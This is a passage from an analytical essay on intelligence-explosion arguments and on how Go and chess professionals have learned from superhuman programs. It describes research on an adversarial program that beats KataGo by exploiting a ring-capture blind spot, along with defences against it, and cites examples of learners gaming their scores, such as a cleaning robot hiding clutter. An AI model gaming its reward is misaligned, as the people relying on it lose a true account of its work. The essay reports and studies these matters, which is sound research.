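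Yudkowsky answered that nobody could have inferred AlphaGo Zero from the range of human ability. No person could reinvent Go theory alone and then beat the world's best players, but the program did both in three days. He also mentioned that Kasparov won a 1999 game against thousands of people who coordinated online with help from four chess masters, so adding more brains doesn't always produce better thinking.

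Go suits his argument because AlphaGo Zero could generate a substitute for Go culture from the rules, which an AI system can't do for chemistry. On the other hand, language models start from a large part of what civilisation has written, so they don't have to learn without human culture, as a child growing up in the jungle would.

Boaz, on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have changed history. Unlike Chollet, he thinks science has been accelerating, because scientists use their results to make further progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He also thinks that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would speed up discovery. If he is right, Chollet's argument counts against a lone superintelligence but not against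 an acceleration of the whole system, including AI. Neither Boaz nor Chollet gave figures for the pace of science. Yudkowsky agreed with Chollet about recent decades but blamed bureaucracy, also without giving evidence.

Klainerman questions where new concepts would come from. Writing in October 2026, after AI had produced results on four of the Millennium Prize Problems, he accepts that such achievements are impressive. But AlphaZero improved within a framework that people had fixed. Newer programs can rewrite parts of their own code or find better training algorithms, but he says they are nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration. He compares them to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but haven't gotten them to sustain one another. He also asks what loss function could have led to the discovery of calculus or quantum mechanics.

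The comparison with artificial life is a fair warning against assuming that components will work together once they are combined. His question about the loss function is a weaker objection. Natural selection had no measure for calculus either, yet by rewarding survival and reproduction it produced people who invented calculus. A simple measure can therefore lead to new concepts, although in that case it took an extremely long time. If AI systems cannot produce such concepts, people will remain part of every important step, and the process cannot run much faster than they do. This would prevent Good's explosion, though AI could still do much of the work between those steps.

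### Walsh and computational complexity

Walsh collected six arguments against an intelligence explosion. The first three are Vinge's point about the fast-thinking dog, that doing a task is different from getting better at learning, and that each improvement may be smaller than the last. He also argues that human intelligence is not a threshold beyond which growth must take off, though some other level might be, and that physics or some undiscovered law of complex systems may limit intelligence. Finally, some problems are so hard that even exponential growth in computing power helps little.

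For example, if a method for finding the shortest route through a list of cities takes twice as long for every city added, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more cities in the same time. There are even mathematical problems that no program can solve in general, however long it runs.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that these results usually describe exact solutions to the worst possible cases. In practice, people can settle for a slightly imperfect solution. Researchers have solved one route problem with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Some beliefs about which problems are hard may also be false, as AI showed in October 2026 by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Go is extremely hard by the formal standards of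 complexity theory, yet programs play it far better than any person.

Go refutes the claim that mathematical limits will keep machines close to people, because programs became superhuman at the game while facing the same limits as human players. Walsh accepted that approximate methods can work well, and argued only that some problems would be too hard even for those. Such problems would restrict what a superintelligence could do, but they don't make one less likely.

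The writer Ramez Naam applied complexity directly to self-improvement. He argued that if designing a mind of intelligence I takes effort proportional to I², an AI of intelligence 2 can design only a mind of intelligence √2, about 1.4, or 70 per cent of its own level. Branwen points out that the AI could copy itself, so its successor need not be less intelligent.

Each new mind could also take longer to design than the last. Naam assumes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Suppose designers of intelligence 1 need one year to build a mind as intelligent as themselves. They would then need four years to build one of intelligence 2. That mind, working twice as fast, would need 16/2, or eight, years to build one of intelligence 4, which would need 64/4, or 16, years to build one of intelligence 8. Intelligence would rise without limit but at a constant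 rate, so there would be no explosion. This conclusion follows if Naam's rule is correct, but he took the square from simulations in chemistry, and designing minds may be easier or harder than that.

### Whether chess was a misleading example

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the success of chess software misled many people. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he argues that chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so more computing power and better algorithms always help, but that knowledge matters at least as much for most important work. A physics student who reaches the frontier after 20 textbooks won't gain a superhuman understanding by reading 200, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she knows. For the same reason, he expected AI systems to level off near human performance on many tasks.

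New knowledge often requires trial and error. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and Lee sees no way to do such work purely by thinking ahead. When he raised this with Bostrom in an interview, Bostrom answered that a more intelligent designer could choose a design that tolerates errors, like Lego bricks that click into place without any measuring. That might make many experiments unnecessary, but the designer would still need to know which materials tolerate errors in this way.

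Lee grants that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task, but he doubts that a single system will do so quickly enough to take over the world, because knowledge of rockets, chips or weapons belongs to many separate organisations. His objection therefore concerns how fast an explosion could happen and how far ahead one system could get.

A critical reader replied under the article that Lee had drawn the line between computing power and knowledge in the wrong place. Even a simple chess program uses knowledge that people learned from thousands of games, such as the rule that a rook is worth five pawns. AlphaZero worked out its own values by playing, which turned computing power into knowledge. In mathematics, the AI results that Klainerman discusses have since gone beyond what people already knew. But a proof, like a game, can be checked entirely on a computer. Lee's argument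 still has force for knowledge that someone has to collect from the world.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders similarly grant in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) that AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster, but deny that this makes AI superior to humans in general. Their logic is correct, since superiority in each other field needs its own evidence.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

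A more intelligent planner may also gain little if the future is hard to predict. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) makes this case with a very simple equation:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9

Starting from x₀ = 0.5, the values run −1.65, 0.82 and so on, and never settle into a repeating pattern. Suppose x is a position in metres and each step takes one second. If we measure the starting position to within one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, our forecast fails after 49 seconds. If we measure it a million times more accurately, the forecast lasts 74 seconds. Each extra decimal place extends the forecast by only about four seconds. Weather is chaotic in the same way, and some researchers think local forecasts can never extend beyond about 16 days.

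The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how close people are to such limits. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites a forecasting tournament on world events in which the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. At least some of these superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on it. If ordinary forecasters had been near the limit, a little more skill could not have tripled how far ahead they could predict. Sotala also cites research suggesting that people can usually consider only about three causes when they imagine how a situation will develop. A computer model can include thousands, though adding more helps only if the model is right.

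People can often control something without predicting it far ahead. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't say where it will lean in a minute, but can keep correcting it. A small advantage may also be enough to win a contest. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* reports that when the chess program Stockfish was already searching hundreds of thousands of positions, doubling that number changed its chosen move only about 5 per cent of the time. But the paper estimates that choosing a better move that often would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. Even at 60 per cent, four such advantages combined would give an expected score of more than 80 per cent.

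Chaos therefore limits what intelligence can achieve, and it is a serious obstacle to forecasting next month's weather. It has much less bearing on whether AI can improve AI, because a researcher can find out whether a new training method works by trying it, without predicting a chaotic world.

### How high a limit might be

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that physical laws, complexity and chaos make unlimited growth impossible, but he objects to inferring that a process must be harmless because it has a limit. A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but no fireproof suit will protect anyone from it. Branwen makes a related point about brains. A person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and he thinks each additional neuron probably brought less benefit than the last, yet people can do things cats can't, such as travel to the Moon.

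Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that the maximum is far above it. He concedes that electronic machines could probably go much further than brains, which are limited by biology. It is hard to take reassurance from a maximum because nobody knows how high it is.

A ceiling on performance would also help people catch up, because Borretti's lifetime argument assumes that machines keep improving. Where machines are close to the best possible performance, as they may be in chess, people have time to study what the machines have found.

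## How far human players have caught up in Go and chess

Chess and Go players now study the programs that beat them. In Go, researchers can measure what the players have learned because databases record every move of the major professional games. Professionals may not consult a program during a match, so any improvement in their moves has to come from their own skill.

### The gap in playing strength

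Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, reached a peak Elo rating of 2,882. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, give 3,641 for Stockfish 16, a version of the leading chess program that its developers have since improved. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. For a gap of 759 points this is 0.0125, or 12 to 13 points from 1,000 games. Riedl and Bogert describe this as 12 wins, but Carlsen could also get there with 25 draws and no wins at all. The comparison is rough, because Stockfish gets its rating from games against other programs and Carlsen got his from games against people. Stockfish's rating is even slightly above the 3,600 that Felten took as the mark of perfect play, so either his estimate was too low or the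 scales don't match.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) put the Elo ratings of the best human Go players at about 3,800 and those of recent programs "far" above 4,000. A player rated 3,800 could expect to score 24 per cent against a program rated exactly 4,000. Against AlphaGo Zero, the same player could expect to win about one game in 2,900, if the program's rating of 5,185 were on the same scale.

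Handicap games show the gap more clearly. The weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. Lantz's *go lives* describes a three-game match in which Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked professional, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a superhuman open-source program. He lost the first game and won the other two. Two stones amount to roughly one extra move at the start. White normally receives about seven points for moving second, which suggests that the player who moves first is about seven points ahead. An extra move takes a player from seven points behind to seven ahead, so it is worth about 14 points.

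Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap, since a player with a 25 per cent chance in each game would still win at least two of them about one time in six. But the match suggests that the best professional is within a move or two of the program, which sounds much closer than one win in thousands of games. Both descriptions can be right, because an opponent that hardly ever makes a mistake can turn a very small lead into a nearly certain win.

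### Professional moves before and after AlphaGo

People have not matched the programs' performance, then, but they may still have understood some of what the programs found. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's move then scores

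100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo's choice leads to a 52 per cent chance of winning and the professional's to 49 per cent, the move scores 97.

The average score of human players' moves in Go had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It then rose by about 0.6 points, adjusted for the player and the move number.

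Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen before in their records. These moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before AlphaGo, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards. The researchers suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. But each game has only one such move, roughly one in sixty of the moves they scored, so its extra improvement directly accounts for less than 2 per cent of the average gain. New sequences might also lead to positions that players handle better, but the comparison doesn't test this.

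Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period, from 2015 to 2019, and only the first 30 moves of each game, a total of 749,190 moves from 24,973 games. They compared play before and after February 2017, when an update to the program Leela first gave the public an AI stronger than any professional. Before the update, professionals' moves lowered their chances of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choices. Afterwards the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Players learned gradually, with the improvement growing from about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the release to 1.3 points later, around half of the original gap.

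Two points per move is a lot. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so if the losses simply added up, a professional would have given away 37 points of winning chances by move 30 in the earlier period and 26 in the later one. (Probabilities don't add up this neatly, but the sum gives an idea of the scale.)

Scoring human moves with a program can mislead, because the program assumes that players of its own strength will finish the game. A move might score well and still be a bad choice for someone who can't find the difficult follow-up. However, Choi and colleagues found that players with better scores also won more often. The improvement came mainly from players making fewer large errors, meaning moves that lowered their chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, and from their worst mistakes being less severe.

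Professionals under 27 improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points more than older ones. Players at every level gained, and the weaker professionals gained most. Choi and colleagues had no record of who trained with a program, so they used age as a proxy, assuming that younger players would adopt programs more readily. The evidence that the programs caused the improvement is therefore indirect. But the timing is consistent with that explanation, and players also became more likely to choose the program's top-ranked move.

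### Copying and understanding

A player could get some of these results just by memorising a program's moves, which would be catching up by using what the machine found without understanding it. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They left out the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out, were also better than before AlphaGo.

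No single test rules out memorisation. A move that is not KataGo's first choice may be its second, or the first choice of the program the player trained with. A whole-board position can be new and still contain a corner that both players know by heart. Together, though, the tests make it hard to believe that professionals only memorised. They seem to apply what they learned to positions they have never seen, which is a large part of understanding, even if it doesn't prove that they can explain why the moves work.

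Some of what professionals have learned from Go programs is easy to put into words. Professionals used to teach that invading a corner early in the game, at the point on the third line from both edges, was a mistake because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. Programs often play this invasion early, and now professionals do too. To study a position, a player can look at several moves the program recommends, with the winning chances for each, then try a different move and see how the program would exploit it. The program doesn't explain its choices, so the player has to work out the reasons from its replies.

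David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, told Scientific American that people would build on such discoveries to "massively increase their potential". The measured gains are more modest. Professionals have reduced their losses by perhaps 30 to 50 per cent in the part of the game that is easiest to prepare.

### Convergence on the same openings

Go players have long relied on joseki, standard corner sequences that leave both sides with about equal chances. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, counted how often professionals used each one between 2003 and 2021, treating the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern. Until 2017, the four most popular patterns made up between 8 and 13 per cent of the total. Soon after Leela's release, the top four's share had reached 37 per cent. The most popular pattern of the new era had hardly ever appeared before but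 quickly rose to 18.7 per cent.

The researchers also report the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. One divided by this index is the number of equally popular patterns that would give the same concentration, so the variety in professional play fell from the equivalent of about 200 patterns to about 20.

The strongest players converged the most on the same patterns. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67 per cent of the patterns started by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 53 per cent for the bottom tenth. *The dual edges of AI* attributes this to the fact that the programs don't explain their moves, since the best players are better able to work out why a new pattern is good and how to continue it. This is compatible with the earlier finding that weaker professionals improved most, because they had more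 mistakes to get rid of and could avoid many of them without mastering the newest pattern.

Falling diversity and the finding by Shin and colleagues that players now leave known sequences earlier can both be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. Shin and colleagues compared each game with all earlier professional games since 1950, while *The dual edges of AI* compares players with others of the same year. If everyone switches to the same new openings, play becomes both more novel and less diverse.

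Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, places this change in a longer history, using more than four centuries of professional records to study how the flow of information among players has shaped their openings. The programs are a more likely cause of the recent convergence than faster communication. Faster communication could also make players converge, because a good new idea now reaches every professional almost at once, but players already had the internet between 2003 and 2016, and concentration stayed low throughout.

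Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive, and that Shin Jin-seo picks the program's move more than 37 per cent of the time. That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because about 40 per cent of all the moves examined in a study by Shin and colleagues matched KataGo's first choice, and most of the moves examined were from before AlphaGo. However, the study counted only the first 60 moves of each game.

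Convergence could result from players learning better openings that the programs had found, or from players giving up judging openings for themselves. Players now spend less of their thinking time on the corner patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where preparing with a program helps much less.

### Harder positions and late mistakes

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked beyond the opening, at the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treat a position as a network whose nodes are groups of connected stones and areas that neither player yet controls. The link between nodes i and j has the weight

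w(i,j) = e^(−d/L) · |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| · √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

where d is the distance between the nodes and L sets how quickly their influence on each other fades with distance. To find the middle factor, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point, let KataGo estimate how much this changes who will end up owning each node (Δᵢ and Δⱼ), and average the product over many such trials. It is large when the fates of the two nodes depend on each other. The E terms reflect the size of an area and the number of empty points next to a group, and 19 is the width of the board.

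They then define the "tension" of a position as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these weights. If six groups form three separate pairs, each linked with weight w, the tension is w. Adding more such pairs would not change it, because the fights are independent. If all six groups depend on one another with the same weight, the tension is 5w, and a player who settles one fight affects all the others.

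Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. Professionals now play positions almost as entangled as those in games between copies of Leela Zero, a program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Better play alone doesn't explain the rise, since tension among amateurs falls as players get stronger, because beginners get into crowded local fights that stronger players avoid.

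Cerioli and colleagues associate the start of the rise in tension with early search programs such as Crazy Stone. That is doubtful, since Choi and colleagues put Crazy Stone below 2,000 on a scale where the best people reach 3,800. Weak programs can help some players. Choi and colleagues describe research by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka on the chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s, which could not yet beat the best players but did help less skilled ones who lacked training partners. Elite Go professionals, however, did not lack training partners. A new generation of players, or a change in the mix of tournaments in the database, might explain the rise from 2008 to 2015 at least as well. The scores that Shin and colleagues calculated hardly improved during those years, so the early rise in tension did not come with much better opening play.

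Professionals still handle these positions less well than programs do. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points on the board by KataGo's estimate. In positions where both sides still had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, professionals since 2016 made errors on 4.4 per cent of their moves, compared with 2.1 per cent for a mixture of programs from computer tournaments. The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate was 5 to 10 per cent between moves 80 and 150 and nearly 15 per cent between moves 170 and 190, while the programs' rate stayed low throughout.

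Without the restriction to contested positions, the programs appear to make four times as many errors as people, because a winning program gives up points for safety and a losing one often plays hopeless invasions instead of resigning. But most of the programs' games were no longer close after the opening, so their late error rate comes from relatively few games. KataGo may also favour moves by programs built like itself, and people get tired and run short of time.

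Even so, the timing of the errors fits what the chess endgames suggested about the limits of human learning. A professional can study an opening idea at home and remember it for years. By move 150 the position is new, several fights may affect one another, and the player has to calculate. Much of the remaining gap is probably in this calculation. The error rates compare people with programs, not with earlier professionals, so they can't show whether players have also improved at calculating.

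### What amateurs learn from a chess program

Professionals have years to study the game and earn their living from it. Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 ordinary players on the chess website Lichess, where anyone can use Stockfish to find the mistakes in a finished game. They measured whether each player's moves became more accurate over up to 50 games against programs on the site.

Players who had asked for more analyses did not become more accurate on average. Analysing lost games was followed by slightly better play, and analysing won games by slightly worse play. Yet players asked for an analysis of 21 per cent of their wins and only 11 per cent of their losses. Keen players are likely both to ask for analyses and to improve anyway, so Riedl and Bogert tried to separate the effect of analysis from that of motivation. After this adjustment, the effects of analysing wins and losses both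 disappeared.

The adjustment partly relies on the questionable assumption that discovering the analysis feature is unrelated to how fast a player would have improved without it. Keener players may well be more likely to explore a website's features. The study also covers a short period, since players who reached 50 games did so in less than two months on average. The study is weak evidence that amateurs can't learn from Stockfish, but fairly good evidence that free access to superhuman analysis is not enough by itself.

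Stronger players on Lichess gained nearly twice as much from each analysis as weaker ones, before any adjustment for motivation. Among Go professionals, the weaker players gained more, but even the weakest professional has spent years learning how to study. The variety of openings on Lichess fell after updates to the analysis feature, much as it had in professional Go.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

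In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas that people might not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero assesses a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, represented by a vector v, and that a larger dot product v·z means the position contains more of the concept. To find v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a vector with as few non-zero entries as possible for which v·z was higher at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse ones. Such a vector may represent something that the preferred plan increases.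 For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the comparison.

For each of the many candidates this produced, they collected positions that illustrated it, then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this weaker network on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This teachability test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then compared how well the patterns in AlphaZero's games and those in human games could reproduce each remaining vector, and kept only the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better. This eliminated another 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original set.

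The grandmasters therefore saw a highly selected sample, and their results can't show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero knows. The results also don't show that 97.6 per cent of it is beyond people. Some of the discarded candidates were ideas that players already had, or applied to only one position. The test also used a neural network as the learner, and what is easy for a network may be hard for a person, or the reverse.

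Each grandmaster first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, including the lines of play behind them, but got no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
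|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports a score of 44 per cent for the fourth grandmaster afterwards, which would be 7 of 16. Together, the four grandmasters went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

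Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error looks too small, because any whole-number changes that fit eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles give one of at least 0.3. With a standard error that large, chance is still not a likely explanation, but much harder to dismiss.

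The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might look harder for strange moves in general, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players of this strength search for such moves anyway. They did run a suitable control on the neural networks, where training on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games produced much less improvement than training on examples of a concept. A second group of grandmasters could have studied ordinary positions too. However, the players may have learned more than their scores suggest, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

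In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then goes back to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. This apparently wasted detour leaves Black's king more exposed because the pawn has advanced, and a few moves later that makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles at first and two of the four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues doubted that their description captured the whole idea. If the grandmaster learned it, it was by recognising a pattern across examples, which is also how players learn much of chess from human teachers.

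### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Cerioli and colleagues caution that neural networks can badly misjudge some arrangements of stones. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could beat it. It mainly won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

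Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who was working with the researchers, learned the method by studying the program's games. Early in 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. He could also win after giving a KataGo-based program nine handicap stones. People had been playing KataGo for over three years without finding this weakness, but a person could easily learn to exploit it once a machine had found it.

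KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: the added positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. They trained new attacking programs against each, and these won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games respectively. Most used new variations on the same trick. The defences stopped some of the older attacks, and a person might find the new ones harder to copy.

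Calling KataGo superhuman is still reasonable if that means it beats strong players who play normally, but wrong if it means it beats anyone, whatever they try. Elo ratings don't show this difference because they average over the opponents a program happens to meet, few of whom try to exploit its blind spot. In 2023 Go programs were still at the stage Yudkowsky had described during the Seoul match, superhuman but exploitable.

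The blind spot should have little effect on the studies that used KataGo to score professional moves, because such rings are rare in professional games. It matters more to a player who wants to rely on the program's evaluation of an unusual position. It also means that a player's results against KataGo may not reflect how well he understands Go. Pelrine beat KataGo in nearly every game, although his general understanding of Go is well below that of Shin Jin-seo, who lost one game in three to it even when given a two-stone handicap.

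## Whether results from games carry over to open-ended work

KataGo misjudged the safety of its rings because its training games almost never contained that attack. Self-play teaches a program about little except the situations that arise when it plays its copies. This was enough to make Go programs superhuman because Go has several features that most work lacks.

AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go, which provided a fast, exact simulator and an automatic score for every game. It played against a copy of itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, which made the results more informative. If either side is equally likely to win, the result of a game carries one bit of information. If one side wins 99 per cent of the time, the result carries only 0.08 bits on average, so a beginner who plays only against champions learns very little from losing.

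The table compares Go with six other kinds of work.

| Work | Known rules | Fast, exact simulator | Automatic score | Matching opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | yes | yes | yes | a copy |
| Poker | yes | yes | yes, but luck makes it noisy | a copy |
| Coding | yes | usually, by running the code | only as good as the tests | none, but graded problems can replace one |
| Formal mathematics | yes | yes | yes, for a given statement | none, but graded problems can replace one |
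| Laboratory science | partly | rarely | slow and noisy | none |
| Forecasting | no | no | yes, but only after the event | other forecasters |
| Running an organisation | no | no | slow, partial and open to dispute | rivals, who are not copies |

### Poker, code and proofs

Simple self-play is unreliable in poker because players can't see one another's cards. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors. A program that always plays rock loses to a new version that plays paper, which loses to one that plays scissors, which loses to rock. The program never improves overall, even though each version beats the last. The poker program Libratus avoided this by averaging over the strategies it tried during training. In a two-player zero-sum game, such an average approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

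The poker program Libratus beat champion players in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it did so partly with bets larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player table. Self-play can therefore work in games with hidden information, since a computer can deal as many hands as the program needs and count the chips afterwards.

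Programming meets the conditions almost as well. A computer can run most code within seconds, and a set of tests can score it. Problems of the right difficulty can take the place of an opponent. In *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025) had one language model both set and solve coding problems, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model received no reward for setting a problem that it always solved or never solved. Otherwise its reward was 1 − s, where s was the share of attempts that succeeded, so the reward was highest for problems it solved only rarely. This is close to self-play, although the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing.

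The main difficulty in carrying results over from games to open-ended work is that a score may not capture the whole aim. In Go, the whole aim is to win, but software can pass every test and still be too tangled for anyone to maintain. Dharna and colleagues collect many cases in which a learner scored well without doing the job. They illustrate the problem with a cleaning robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter and so might hide things in the wrong cupboards.

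Formal mathematics has a much better way to score results, because Lean checks every step of a proof. But somebody still has to decide what is worth proving, and Lean can't score that choice. It also can't show whether a new definition will be useful, which mathematicians may take years to find out.

### Laboratories, forecasts and organisations

In laboratory science, researchers are still trying to discover the rules. A simulator can help where they understand the physics well. DeepMind trained a program in simulation to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, and the program then worked on the real machine. Nobody has a comparable simulator of the human body, so new drugs still need physical testing. Luuk (2026) writes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that making a new compound takes days to weeks, testing whether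 it is toxic takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years.

A forecaster gets an exact score, because the event either happens or doesn't, but the score may take a year to arrive. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out whether 70 per cent was the right probability. A program can practise on old questions if its training data did not contain the answers, but the number of old questions is limited.

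The director of a company has even less to learn from. Profits come late, and they depend on luck and on other people's decisions. Much of the work also involves people whose gains are not the director's losses, and Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, points out that it is not always clear what "superhuman" would mean in such situations. His example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing increases the total payoff but lets the other player stop next and take the larger share. The player with the last turn earns more by stopping, so the other player earns more by stopping on the turn before, and so on back to the first move. By this reasoning, the first player should stop at once and take a very small payoff. In experiments, people usually continue for a while and earn much more.

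A program that learned only from copies of itself might settle on stopping at once, and then do worse with people than an average person does. Something similar happened in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained a program by self-play alone on a version without conversation. Its style of play was incompatible with that of programs that had started from human games, and the researchers suggested that self-play might not be enough for superhuman Diplomacy. This difficulty is much worse in an organisation, because its staff and customers also change their habits.

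### The optimists' case

David Silver of the AlphaGo team and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), think AI can do without a perfect simulator. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that programs like AlphaZero could discover things for themselves, but only in closed problems. Language models became far more general by imitating what people write, but lost much of that ability to discover. Silver and Sutton expect the next systems to be both general and able to make discoveries, because those systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years.

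This requires scores based on real results. If a person grades a plan before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn to prefer a plan whose merits the grader misses. Silver and Sutton prefer measurements, such as exam results or a runner's heart rate. A user could ask for help getting fitter, and the system would learn which measurements to improve, adjusting its choice when the user was dissatisfied. That makes the cleaning robot's trick harder, though not impossible, because the system has to satisfy the user as well as improve the measurements.

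In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver gives a reason to expect such learning to produce new ideas. A program tries small changes and keeps those that work. It makes millions of these "micro discoveries", each building on the last, and eventually reaches ideas that no person has had. His account doesn't depend on anything specific to Go.

Developers have already moved partway in this direction by training language models on tasks that a computer can check. DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated about 100 million more through its own attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with recent gains in coding and mathematics, but adds that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow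 to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Silver and Sutton argue more convincingly that useful scores exist than that programs will learn from them quickly. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day, 220 days a year, for 40 years has 220,000 consultations. A medical assistant program with a million users a day could have that many in under six hours, and every copy could share what it learned. But if a treatment takes a year to work, the program must wait a year for the results, just as the doctor must. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials cannot finish overnight, and write that such delays may act as a natural brake on AI's self-improvement.

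### What a slow experiment costs

Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, has modelled how much a better choice of experiments can make up for slow ones. In his model, an agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r would turn out to be useful. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore

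β + (1 − β)r

An agent with β = 1 always chooses well and succeeds every time. Compared with an ordinary agent, for which β is 0.1, it makes progress faster by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9r)

The factor is 1.8 if half the hypotheses are useful and 6.9 if one in twenty is. As useful hypotheses become rarer, it approaches 10 but never exceeds it. For any two agents, the limit is the ratio of their values of β.

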